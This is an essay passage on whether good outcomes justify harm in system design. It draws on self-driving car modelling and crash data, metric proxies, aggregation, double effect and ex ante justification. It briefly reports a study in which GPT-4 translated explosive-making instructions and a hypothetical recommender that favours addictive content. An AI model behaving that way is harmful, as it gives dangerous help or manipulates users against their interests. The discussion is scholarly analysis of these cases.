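A much more careful version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and over 90 per cent of crashes involve human error. Some people think self-driving cars should be nearly flawless before anyone may sell them. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, presents research by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who modelled how such a delay would affect the number of road deaths.

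Kalra and Groves compared two policies for introducing self-driving cars. Under the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. They improve as they cover more miles, becoming about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and account for 80 per cent of all driving after 40 years. Under the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect, and the cars reach the same share of driving in 30 years. By 2070 the first policy has saved an estimated 1.1 million lives and the second 580,000. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early introduction saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios, and more in the long term in all of them.

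Part of this result follows from the assumptions. If a car is safer than a human driver from its first day, every mile it takes over reduces the expected number of deaths, and a delay loses that reduction. Early cars could do net harm mainly by increasing traffic. Cars that are 10 per cent safer would kill slightly more people overall if they led people to travel 12 per cent further, since 0.9 × 1.12 is just over 1. The model allows for changes in how much people drive.

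Kalra also pointed out that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry, and she thought the right moment to introduce self-driving cars was probably somewhere between the two extremes. Suppose that only early introduction risks a backlash, and that a backlash would mean self-driving cars never saved anyone. On the published totals, early introduction would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 47 per cent.

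Nine years later, there are real crash records to compare with the model. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its own. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, describes its independent study.

| Who did the analysis | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Compared with human drivers in the same areas |
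|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Any injury | 81% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Serious enough for a person to report to the police | 68% fewer |

Waymo's first figure amounts to about 3 crashes where average drivers would have had 58. The IIHS result varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where there was little data.

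These records make a strong case for Waymo's cars, but they do not test the policy that Kalra and Groves defended, which was to release cars that are barely better than people. A fleet with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes is much closer to the standard of the cautious policy, and it reached that standard well before 2040. The records also cover only one company, because Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage. People still make the policy argument. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

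### Measuring the benefit by the objective itself

To compare B with H, a designer needs a measure of the benefit that does not assume the answer. Companies often report the benefit using the proxy, such as users gained or minutes watched. Bosworth went further and claimed that growth was perhaps the one area where "the metrics do tell the true story".

If he was wrong and each new connection did people no good on balance, a competent growth team would still have increased the number of connections. Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and a rise in connections is about equally likely whether or not people benefit.

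The proxy also has no price. Suppose a new feed gets each of 20,000 viewers to watch for two more minutes a week and costs a restaurant $1,000 in weekly sales. The benefit of the extra minutes is how much more they are worth to viewers than whatever they would have done instead. It exceeds the harm only if it averages more than 2.5 cents a minute, or $1.50 an hour. If half the minutes are worth 5 cents more than the alternative and the other half, which the viewers regret, are worth 3 cents less, the total benefit is only $400 a week, though the platform could still report 40,000 extra minutes.

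Kalra and Groves avoid this problem because they count lives on both sides. The crash records, however, do not measure lives directly. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so 37,000 deaths a year is roughly one for every 86 million miles. At that rate, about three deaths would be expected in the distance Waymo's cars have covered. A fleet no safer than average would, by luck, cover that distance without a death about one time in twenty. Serious-injury crashes therefore have to serve as a proxy for deaths. They are a fairly good one, since the same kinds of impact cause both, though Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the rarity of catastrophic crashes and the cars' restriction to pre-mapped city roads as limits of the data.

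Some critics reject the idea of a common scale. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that people differ so much in what they value that no single number can represent what is good for all of them. This is a serious problem when the result depends on the exact weight given to the harm. But if the benefit exceeds the harm at every weight that a reasonable person on either side might propose, people can agree on the comparison without agreeing on the weight. A comparison of lives with lives often meets this condition, while a comparison of viewing minutes with a restaurant's business may not.

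### Why the maximum is usually too far

Even if the objective measures a real benefit and everyone agrees on how much weight to give the harm, a designer who maximises the objective usually pursues it past the point where further gains justify the added harm.

Let $x$ be the number of notifications an app sends each user per day. The benefit is $10x - x^2$, because the first few notifications are more useful than later ones. The harm is $2x$, because each notification disturbs somebody else in the room by the same amount.

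| $x$ | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 4.9 | 24.99 | 9.8 | 15.19 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 15 |

The benefit is greatest at $x = 5$. There, a designer can truthfully say that the benefit, 25, far exceeds the harm, 10. But reducing $x$ from 5 to 4.9 lowers the benefit by only 0.01 and the harm by 0.2, which is 20 times as much. (A value like 4.9 can be an average over several days.) Reducing $x$ from 5 to 4.99 lowers the benefit by 0.0001 and the harm by 0.02, which is 200 times as much.

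The reason is that a smooth curve is flat at its peak. If we move a small distance $\varepsilon$ away from the peak $x^*$ of a benefit $f(x)$, the loss is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,|f''(x^*)|\,\varepsilon^2,$$

while the harm $h(x)$ falls by approximately $h'(x^*)\,\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, $\varepsilon^2$ is far smaller, so the first step back always averts more harm than it costs in benefit. It pays to keep going until the two slopes are equal:

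$$f'(x) = h'(x), \qquad 10 - 2x = 2, \qquad x = 4.$$

A consequentialist therefore has a reason to stop short of the maximum that doesn't depend on any principle about rights. Knowing that the harm is still rising at the maximum is enough to justify stopping short of it, but working out how far short requires knowing how fast the harm is rising. If the harm were $4x$, the best choice would be 3.

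The example also shows that the scale premise is easy to satisfy. The benefit exceeds the harm at every value of $x$ between 0 and 8, including values beyond the maximum, where additional notifications reduce the benefit and increase the harm. The good outweighs the bad under nearly all of these policies, but only one of them is best. A policy should instead be judged by whether the last increase in notifications added more benefit than harm.

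The argument has exceptions:

- *Corner solutions.* The best available option may lie at a limit and not at a peak. If the benefit is $10x$ and $x$ cannot exceed 5, the benefit is still rising steeply at 5. Stepping back to 4.9 costs 1 and averts only 0.2, so the designer should stay at the limit. Replacing human drivers with safer cars may be like this, since each additional mile helps until no human-driven miles remain.
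- *Jumps.* There may be no option slightly below the maximum. Nine tenths of a bridge is no use to anyone, and a drug may do nothing below a certain dose.
- *Harm that does not vary.* If the app does 10 units of harm however many notifications it sends, stepping back from 5 reduces the benefit and averts nothing. The choice is then between running the app at its maximum and not running it.

If the harm falls as $x$ rises, the designer should go past the maximum instead of stopping before it.

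Exceptions are less common in systems with many settings. A feed may have thousands, and at a smooth peak, a small change to any one of them barely affects the benefit. To reduce the harm, the designer needs to find only one setting that affects it. The antipsychotic drug in the previous section is an example from medicine, since a lower dose averted most of the expected harm with little loss of benefit.

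Bosworth justified growth work as a whole, "All of it". But the total good that Facebook does could at most justify having Facebook. The most dubious method of importing people's contacts has to be justified by the good that method adds. The memo contains the beginnings of a reply in Bosworth's claim that the best products don't win and the ones everyone uses do. That would make growth a case with a jump, in which a company that falls slightly behind loses the whole market. But if a rival had won that market, people would have been connected through the rival. Facebook would have lost nearly everything, but the argument is about overall outcomes, and the world would have lost only the difference between two social networks.

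Kalra and Groves compared release dates and levels of safety, which leaves out many other alternatives. A company can start in a few places and expand. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. If a gradual start teaches the cars nearly as much as a national release and injures fewer people, the alternatives premise rules out the national release even if it would save lives overall. (Legal tests of necessity, which a later section covers, ask a similar question.)

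Maximising safety alone has the same flaw as maximising any other single objective. Laufer and colleagues point out that a carmaker whose only objective was safety would build a car that never left its parking space.

### Adding up across people

*Aggregation* means adding up benefits and harms that fall on different people. The permission premise depends on it whenever the people who gain are not the people who lose.

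John Rawls made the classic objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person with a bad tooth may sensibly accept an hour of pain now to avoid months of it later, because the same person has both the pain and the relief. Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends this reasoning from one person to a whole society, and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons, which philosophers call the *separateness of persons*. When viewers gain $2,000 worth of enjoyment and a restaurant owner loses $1,000, no one receives the net gain of $1,000, because the gain and the loss fall on different people.

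Kloumann and Tygert give a mathematical example of how improving a total can leave some individuals worse off. Suppose a clinic has one noisy measurement from each of three unrelated patients and wants to estimate their true values. The obvious method is to use each patient's own measurement. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein described a method that instead pulls all three estimates towards a value chosen in advance, by an amount that depends on all three measurements. They proved that it has a smaller expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. Kloumann and Tygert find it bizarre that data from unrelated people should improve the estimates, but the improvement is only in the total. A patient with an unusual true value may get a worse estimate on average, and the clinic's lower total error doesn't benefit that patient.

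The separateness of persons is an objection to a way of reasoning, and it does not by itself settle what to do when somebody must lose. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek considers six people who will die without a certain drug. One of them needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Taurek's radical conclusion was that he would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. He argued that five deaths are not worse for anyone than one death, because nobody suffers all five.

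If Taurek is right, the difference between 1.1 million lives and 580,000 is no reason to prefer the first policy. Most people find that impossible to believe. The usual reply is that each of the five matters as much as the one, so five matter more. Counting lives this way doesn't require treating the five as a single person who dies five times.

T. M. Scanlon's position in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is less extreme. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on the arm of Jones, a technician in a television station's transmitter room, and is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If it waits until the match ends in an hour, he will go on suffering, though his injury will not get worse. Scanlon thinks the station must free Jones at once, however many people are watching. In his view, we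 should compare individuals' complaints one at a time. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football. A million such objections do not add up to a stronger one, because no single person has the combined objection. Scanlon does think we should go by the number of people when the individual complaints are equally serious, as when we can save either one life or two.

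This view treats the two defences very differently. With self-driving cars, the main loss on each side is somebody's death, so the number of people affected matters and the policy that saves more lives is easier to justify. With Facebook, a person whom terrorists kill has a far stronger complaint than someone who misses out on an old classmate's holiday photographs, whether there are a thousand such users or a billion. Bosworth could have made a better defence using his own example of a life saved from suicide, because he would then have been comparing lives with lives. But he would have needed an estimate of how many lives Facebook saves and how many are lost because of it, and the memo contains none.

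Consequentialists reply that refusing to add up small benefits creates worse problems. Alastair Norcross defends aggregation in *Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives* (1997). A great many people losing their legs would be worse than one death, and a far greater number losing a finger would be worse still. Continuing in small steps, we arrive at some enormous number of mild headaches. If each stage is worse than the one before, and "worse than" is transitive (if C is worse than B and B is worse than A, then C is worse than A), the headaches are worse than the death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either identify the step that fails or give up transitivity, both of which are difficult.

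Norcross also argues that we already accept such trades. A lower national speed limit would save lives and only slightly inconvenience each driver, yet few people think a government is obliged to impose one.

The argument from small steps shows only that *some* number of headaches is worse than a death, and that number may be too large to matter. If each step requires ten times as many people, ten steps lead from one death to ten billion headaches, which is more than one for every person alive. Even if Norcross's conclusion is right, a platform with three billion users could then have too few for their minor pleasures to outweigh a death. The speed limit example has a different weakness, because the drivers who save time also run the risk, whereas a restaurant owner who never opens the app gets no share of its benefit. The example's appeal may therefore come from *ex ante* justification,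 the subject of the next section, and not from aggregation.

Waymo's records suggest that its self-driving cars have avoided the same problem, giving passengers convenience without injuring more pedestrians. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 that injured cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. Injury crashes were also less frequent in every other category that Waymo lists.

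Some people may be no safer in such a car, though. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones, because nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. If a driver's risk depends only on how well they drive, an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would leave someone worse off only if they were already more than five times safer than average. If the cars were only 10 per cent safer, anyone whose risk was more than 10 per cent below average would be worse off. Kalra and Groves's early cars would therefore have put many careful drivers in more danger to save the victims of careless ones, unless the careful drivers declined to use them. Kalra and Groves's totals would be just as good in either case.

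### Who is entitled to judge

Designers sometimes avoid the question of entitlement by calling a decision optimal, as if it simply followed from a calculation. Laufer and colleagues object that it is a category error to call an economic policy or a workforce strategy optimal without specifying the decision and the objective. They consider this especially suspect where people dispute the aims, such as in university admissions and criminal sentencing.

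Specifying the objective does not justify the optimal solution either. Laufer and colleagues ask us to replace "maximise" with "minimise" in an optimisation problem, which makes the worst option the optimal one. In the first section's ranking service, maximising minutes selects the false rumour and the diet clip, while minimising them selects the friend's news and the bicycle lesson, which viewers would call time well spent and which hurt nobody. Each pair is optimal for its own problem, so somebody still has to judge which problem was worth solving.

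People who stand to benefit from a harmful act may be poor judges of whether its outcomes justify it. In the essay *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argues that evolution has shaped people to believe they are acting for the good of the group when they are benefiting themselves. Someone who would gain power by breaking the rules will tend to see good reasons why doing so would make everyone better off. Their feeling that the end justifies the means is therefore weak evidence that it does. Yudkowsky concludes that people should follow rules such as "do not cheat to seize power, even for the good of the tribe". He regards this as consequentialism one level up, because people should adopt the rule to avoid the terrible consequences of reasoning without it.

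The memo fits his description. Bosworth wrote that Facebook did not connect people for its own benefit or for its share price, but also that the company would not be half its size without aggressive growth tactics. Both statements could be true, but someone in his position is a poor judge of that. RAND disclosed a less direct interest. Kalra's husband had co-founded and was president of a robotics company that developed self-driving vehicles, and RAND stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the research. Such an interest makes independent checking more valuable, though it does not make a result wrong, and the report was peer reviewed.

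Suppose biased designers propose 100 harmful projects and claim that good overall outcomes justify the harm in each case. If ten projects have a net gain of 10 units each and the other 90 have a net loss of 5 each, carrying out all 100 would produce a net loss of 350 units.

| Who decides | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers, who approve half of the bad projects | 9 | 45 | −135 |
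| Reviewers with no stake, who approve a tenth of them | 9 | 9 | +45 |
| Nobody, because a rule forbids all such projects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A flat ban does better than trusting the designers, even though it blocks ten good projects, and independent review does better than either. Trusting the designers might do better than the ban if good projects were more common or more valuable, so the example doesn't support a single rule for every case. But it shows that a consequentialist can accept the permission premise and still deny that designers are entitled to apply it to their own work.

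This is the approach of *rule consequentialism*, according to which people should follow the rules that would have the best consequences if generally followed. *Act consequentialism* evaluates each act separately. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) illustrates the difference with a queue. I might do more good by pushing in if my time is worth more than yours, but if everyone reasoned this way there would be no queues.

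Roff also argues that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward, builds act utilitarianism into machines. Both choose whatever scores highest, but a utilitarian has to count the welfare of everyone affected, which a system that maximises viewing time does not do. A company therefore cannot justify its system on utilitarian grounds merely because the system maximises something.

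The standard objection to rule consequentialism is that it leads to "rule worship". If breaking a rule would clearly do more good, a person who cares about consequences seems to have no reason to keep it. But if the rule makes an exception for every such case, following it leads to the same choices as act consequentialism. Roff thinks that rule utilitarianism does tend to collapse in this way. The argument from bias answers this objection in the case of designers. If the rule in the example had an exception for projects that are clearly worth it, the designers would decide which projects qualified, and they would approve the same 45 bad ones. The rule is therefore useful only if designers follow it even when they feel sure that a project is worth it.

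Yudkowsky limits his conclusion to humans. He thinks that a well-designed AI, with accurate estimates and no inborn tendency to be corrupted by power, could be right to sacrifice one person to save five. But even an uncorrupted system can overestimate benefits, because choosing the option with the highest estimate favours overestimates as well as real value. Laufer and colleagues give an example from finance, where a famous method for choosing investments by optimisation gave the most weight to the assets with the largest estimation errors, and sometimes did worse than dividing the money equally. A system could therefore cause real harm for the sake of a benefit it has overestimated.

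Independent review requires information that companies often keep to themselves. Waymo uses its own approval process to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough. It says its published crash comparisons are not meant to settle that question, though they do let outsiders check whether the cars have reduced crashes. American rules require operators of self-driving cars to report their crashes but not the miles they drive, and IIHS concluded that the current system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Its researchers counted ten crashes between 2021 and 2024 that involved Zoox, a Waymo competitor, and were serious enough to report to the police, but they could not tell whether that was a good record without knowing the mileage.

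## Intended means, foreseen side effects and risks fixed in advance

Two systems can do the same amount of good and the same amount of harm, yet differ in whether the harm helps to produce the good or only accompanies it. Many people think this difference matters. According to the doctrine of *double effect*, we may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong.

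The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the 13th century that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. In the standard modern example, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber destroys a weapons factory and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Many judge that only the tactical bomber may go ahead, even if both kill the same number of people.

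### The conditions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote a version precise enough for a computer to check. An action complies with the doctrine if:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net benefit is greater than some positive amount γ.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
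5. The agent would prefer a situation in which the action was unnecessary.

In symbols, the condition on net benefit is

$$\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f\in\alpha_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in\alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\Big)>\gamma.$$

The action at time $t$ brings about the facts in $\alpha_I$ and ends those in $\alpha_T$. The value of fact $f$ at time $y$ is $\mu(f,y)$, and the horizon $H$ is how far ahead we look. Habits take time to do damage, so a feed that passes when $H$ is one evening may fail when $H$ is a year.

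Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their program on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing someone in front of it. The program approved the switch, which met every condition, and rejected the push, which failed only the fourth.

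To decide whether a harm is a means, the program removes everything involved in the harm from its model and checks whether the benefit disappears. Switching the trolley to the side track still saves the two people if nobody is on that track, so the harm there is a side effect. The harm of pushing someone in front of the trolley is a means, because the trolley doesn't stop if there is nobody to push.

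Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that this definition is imperfect, and the false rumour in our ranking service shows one problem with it. If we remove the restaurant, there is no rumour to watch, so the definition would count the restaurant's loss as a means. But the service gains nothing from that loss. A better test removes the harm and leaves the victim in place. If everyone watched the rumour and still ate at the restaurant, the service would get the same six minutes of viewing.

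### Would the objective still be met if the harm vanished?

Suppose a company powers a data centre with gas turbines that pollute the air of a nearby town. The pollution is a side effect, because the data centre would do just as much computing without it.

Suppose a feed keeps its average user watching for 50 minutes a day. Users would choose to watch for 30 of those minutes, and they watch for the other 20 because they can't get themselves to stop. The compulsion is a means to those 20 minutes, because without it the score would fall by 40 per cent. The designer might say that the objective would still be met, since people would still watch, but what matters is whether the score falls.

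The same feed also has side effects. Users who stay up late on it are tired the next day, but if a pill cured their tiredness, they would spend no less time on the feed.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as intending an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if something else were going to destroy the car. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

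This test gives the same results as before for our two cases. If the town's air were going to be just as dirty anyway, the company would still run its turbines. But if users were going to watch compulsively whatever the feed showed them, there would be no reason to pick posts that cause compulsive watching.

Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. The feed's ranking leads to compulsion, which leads to more minutes of use, whereas the data centre's pollution doesn't lead to anything the agent values. An auditor could diagram these paths before anyone argues about motives, although being on such a path doesn't prove that an outcome was intended.

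### Harms that are close to the means

A designer may reply that the company wanted the minutes and never wanted anyone to suffer. This reply raises what philosophers call the *problem of closeness*. Some harms are so close to an agent's means that it is hard to say whether the agent intends them. For example, traditional Catholic teaching permits a doctor to remove the cancerous womb of a pregnant woman but forbids an abortion to save her life. The fetus dies in both cases, and it is difficult to explain why its death is a side effect in the first case and a means in the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged.

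If agents may describe their intentions as narrowly as they like, the doctrine forbids almost nothing. Someone who kills a suspected enemy could claim to have intended only his own future safety.

Whether the feed's harm is a means or a side effect depends on what the harm is. If it consists only of tiredness and neglected work, it is a side effect, because the feed would work without either. If being unable to stop is itself a harm, that harm is a means, because the feed depends on it. The second view is more plausible, since a person who tries to put the phone down and can't has lost some control over their own life, even on an evening when they had nothing else to do.

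The philosopher Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking about the victim's involvement instead of the harm. In *direct agency*, an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they come to harm as a result. In *indirect agency*, the victims' involvement doesn't serve the agent's purpose in this way. Quinn thought direct agency isn't always wrong but needs a larger benefit to justify it than indirect agency does.

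By this standard, the feed harms its users directly, since it depends on their watching, while the data centre harms the townspeople indirectly. But the users' tiredness now counts as direct harm, because it comes from the watching that the company wanted. Quinn's distinction is easier to apply than the original one, but more harms count as serious under it, including some that don't contribute to the feed's success.

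People's moral opinions can also affect which harms they call intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joshua Knobe's finding that we are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if we disapprove of it. If a bystander diverts a trolley and kills one person, we tend to call the death a side effect when the aim was to save five people, but are more inclined to call it intended when the aim was to spare a rare wildflower. People who dislike social media may likewise be too quick to say that compulsive use was intended. It is better to start by estimating how much less time people would spend on the feed without compulsive use.

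### An optimiser that intends nothing

An optimiser tried thousands of rankings and kept the ones that produced the most viewing, so perhaps nobody at the company decided to make the feed compulsive.

Ward and colleagues use an invented recommender to show how this could happen. A user is in the mood for either comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches the mood or is addictive. The recommender scores 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. If it always predicts the mood correctly, it can score 1 by matching the mood or by showing addictive content, so the objective gives no reason to prefer matching, the helpful policy. If its predictions are sometimes wrong, matching scores lower. With 90 per cent accuracy, it scores 0.9 on average, while addictive content still scores 1.

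Ward and colleagues define intention by behaviour, so their definition can be applied without access to a system's inner workings. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when someone else guarantees that outcome. They tested this on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance.

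The test can also give strange results. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but the test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

We could retrain a feed's recommender on simulated users who ignore addictive content. If it switches to matching posts to the users' moods, it had been choosing addictive posts because they were addictive. Compulsion was therefore a means to its objective, whether or not a recommender can have intentions.

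Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that verifying whether a system complies with double effect requires access to its intentions, so a complete black box cannot be verified. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so in their view only the other complies. The two cars would behave differently, though, if they could easily avoid the dog. Testing them in many situations could therefore reveal much about their intentions that a single collision does not.

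Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, raises a different worry about machines without intentions. Part of what is wrong with pushing someone in front of a trolley may be the pusher's attitude of treating another human being as a tool. A robot has no such attitude, so if the wrong lies in the attitude, it may be permissible for a robot to push someone when it would be wrong for a person to. Eggert calls this the problem of *Perverting Permissibility*. One solution she suggests is to focus on the victims' rights, for example with a rule that a weapon must never kill civilians.

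We can also look for the attitude in the people who deploy the robot. If they know that it will push people in front of trolleys to stop them, their plan uses those people as much as if they did the pushing themselves. This fits the view that the humans who design or deploy a system are morally responsible for what it does, which Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, describe as the majority view among machine ethicists and policymakers.

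Designers don't necessarily intend every means an optimiser finds. A designer who has no idea that a feed works through compulsion, for example, doesn't intend the compulsion. Eggert discusses the view that people who deploy a harmful system may be reckless if they knew of the risk and negligent if they didn't. Negligence requires that they should have known, which is easier to show if a little testing would have revealed the risk.

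### After the designer has been told

Suppose researchers now tell the designer that 20 of the 50 minutes users spend on the feed are compulsive, and offer a new ranking that would remove those 20 minutes. The designer keeps the old objective.

Ward and colleagues distinguish between *direct intent*, which requires wanting an outcome, and *indirect intent*, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what someone wants. After the report, the designer has at least indirect intent. Whether it is direct depends on why the designer rejected the new ranking. A designer who rejected it because it would lose 20 minutes is now relying on compulsion to reach those minutes, but one who rejected it because it also exposed users' private messages might gladly give up the minutes once someone fixed the flaw.

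The company with the data centre might likewise refuse to buy a filter because of its price. The pollution would still be a side effect, since the company would be no worse off if the pollution vanished by itself. But being a side effect is not enough to justify a harm. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that people who cause foreseen harm must accept some burden or risk to reduce it. If the filter costs $2 million a year and prevents illnesses that cost the town $10 million, the company should buy it, whatever its intentions.

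The designer also struggles to meet the fifth condition, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain as a requirement that the action be unavoidable. They left it out of their formal version because it is hard to compute. The bystander in the trolley case didn't start the trolley and can't stop it, but a designer who regrets that maximising minutes makes people compulsive can stop maximising minutes.

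Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, think that an agent's intentions affect how we should judge the agent's reasoning, but not whether the act is permissible. If they are right, we should assess the feed and the data centre in the same way, by their harms, benefits and alternatives. The report still matters on this view, because the designer can no longer claim not to know about the harm. That knowledge counts against a designer who does nothing, but designers also need it to decide how to reduce the harm.

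Users may know less than the designer. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people may know that a recommender is meant to maximise their time on a platform and still not know how it does so. A designer who has read the report and keeps it secret leaves users less able to protect themselves.

### Deciding before anyone knows who will be harmed

Designers also have a defence that doesn't depend on what they intended. They can argue that when they wrote the program, nobody knew who would gain or lose, and everyone's prospects improved. This is an *ex ante justification*, which defends a policy to each person by citing the risks and benefits that person faced before the outcome was known.

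A designer who relies on it must hold that writing a program differs morally from doing what the program does. The *Reduction to Acts Thesis* is the contrary view that we may program a machine to do something in a given situation if and only if an impartial person would be permitted to do the same thing in that situation. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) reject the thesis, arguing that programming a machine gives it a disposition, and that the ethics of creating a disposition differs from the ethics of acting on it.

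It may be right to program a robot to respond in a way that it would be wrong to order at the time. One reason is that other people may know how the robot is programmed and act differently as a result. Suppose the police announce that their robots will respond to any kidnapping with lethal force, even if the hostages die. If this deterred every kidnapper, it might be right to program the robots this way, although it would be wrong for an officer to order such an attack during a real kidnapping.

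A second argument comes from a 2017 chapter by Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*, they start from the view that robots are not really moral agents. Francis and Karhu report the chapter's argument as follows. It may be wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, yet permissible to impose a 0.01 per cent chance of death on someone for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing the headaches. This would be true if our reasons against causing harm weaken faster than our reasons to provide benefits as the harms and benefits become less likely. Self-driving cars rarely face a conflict between respecting someone's rights and doing the most good, so a programmer might be allowed to ignore rights in those rare cases.

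Francis and Karhu doubt that reasons against harming and reasons to benefit respond so differently to probability. They also point out that the argument fails at scale. If each car has a 0.01 per cent chance of meeting such a conflict, the chance that none of 100,000 cars meets one is

$$0.9999^{100{,}000} \approx 0.0045\%.$$

The manufacturer should expect about ten conflicts. A ranking service that makes billions of choices a day is in the same position, because a harm that is very unlikely in any one choice is almost certain to happen to somebody.

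### Medical Robot

Francis and Karhu base their own argument on uncertainty about who will be harmed. In their example, Medical Robot, three unconscious patients have the same disease. Ali has blood type A, Bianca has type B and Annabelle has type AB. The disease will soon enter an A, B or AB stage, the same one for all three, and each stage is equally likely. Without treatment, the patient whose blood type matches the stage will survive and the other two will die. With a drug, the matching patient will die and the other two will recover. The robot must give the drug to all three or to nobody.

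Once the stage is known, giving the drug means knowingly killing a particular healthy patient to save two others. Most people think this is wrong. But suppose someone must program the robot irreversibly before the disease enters its final stage. At the time of programming, the drug cuts each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and it seems permissible to program the robot to give it. If both judgements are right, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false.

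Double effect doesn't explain these judgements. The two patients would recover even if the third survived the drug, so the death is a side effect whether or not anyone knows who will die. But knowing who will die changes whether the decision can be justified to each patient.

A defender of the thesis can appeal to the *Principle of Full Information*, which Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve proposed in 2013. Under this principle, we must rank one option above another now if we know that we would rightly do so once we learned the facts, whatever they turn out to be. In Medical Robot, we know that we would refuse to give the drug once we learned the stage, whether it was A, B or AB. The defender can therefore argue that the drug is also unacceptable before we know the stage.

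Francis and Karhu reply that the principle conflicts with other common judgements. Many people think we should prevent one death rather than any number of headaches. Yet delivering millions of aspirins puts more vehicles on the road, which is almost certain to kill someone. If we knew who would die, we would have to save that person and leave the headaches untreated. The principle therefore implies that we should stop delivering aspirin for headaches even though we don't know who will die, which almost nobody believes.

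They also argue directly for giving the shared drug. Suppose each patient has a separate drug that affects nobody else. Ali's drug cuts his risk from 2/3 to 1/3, so giving it to him is like performing a dangerous operation that is much safer than leaving his cancer untreated. The same reasoning applies to Bianca and Annabelle. Giving all three their separate drugs has the same result as giving the shared one, so giving the shared drug must be permissible too.

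The Principle of Full Information doesn't forbid giving any one of the drugs, because each might save its patient. A critic could object to giving all three, since that will certainly kill someone, while each drug alone only might. But giving Bianca her drug doesn't make Ali's any more dangerous for him, so it is hard to see why he should lose his better chance.

The argument won't persuade everyone to reject the thesis. A utilitarian would give the drug even when the victim is known, and so sees no difference between programming the robot and acting directly.

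### When the odds are unequal

Now suppose the AB stage has a probability of 80 per cent, and the A and B stages have 10 per cent each.

| Patient | Risk of death without the drug | Risk of death with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Ali (type A) | 90% | 10% |
| Bianca (type B) | 90% | 10% |
| Annabelle (type AB) | 20% | 80% |
| Expected deaths | 2 | 1 |

The drug still halves the expected number of deaths, but it quadruples Annabelle's risk, so we can't justify it to her by pointing to her own prospects.

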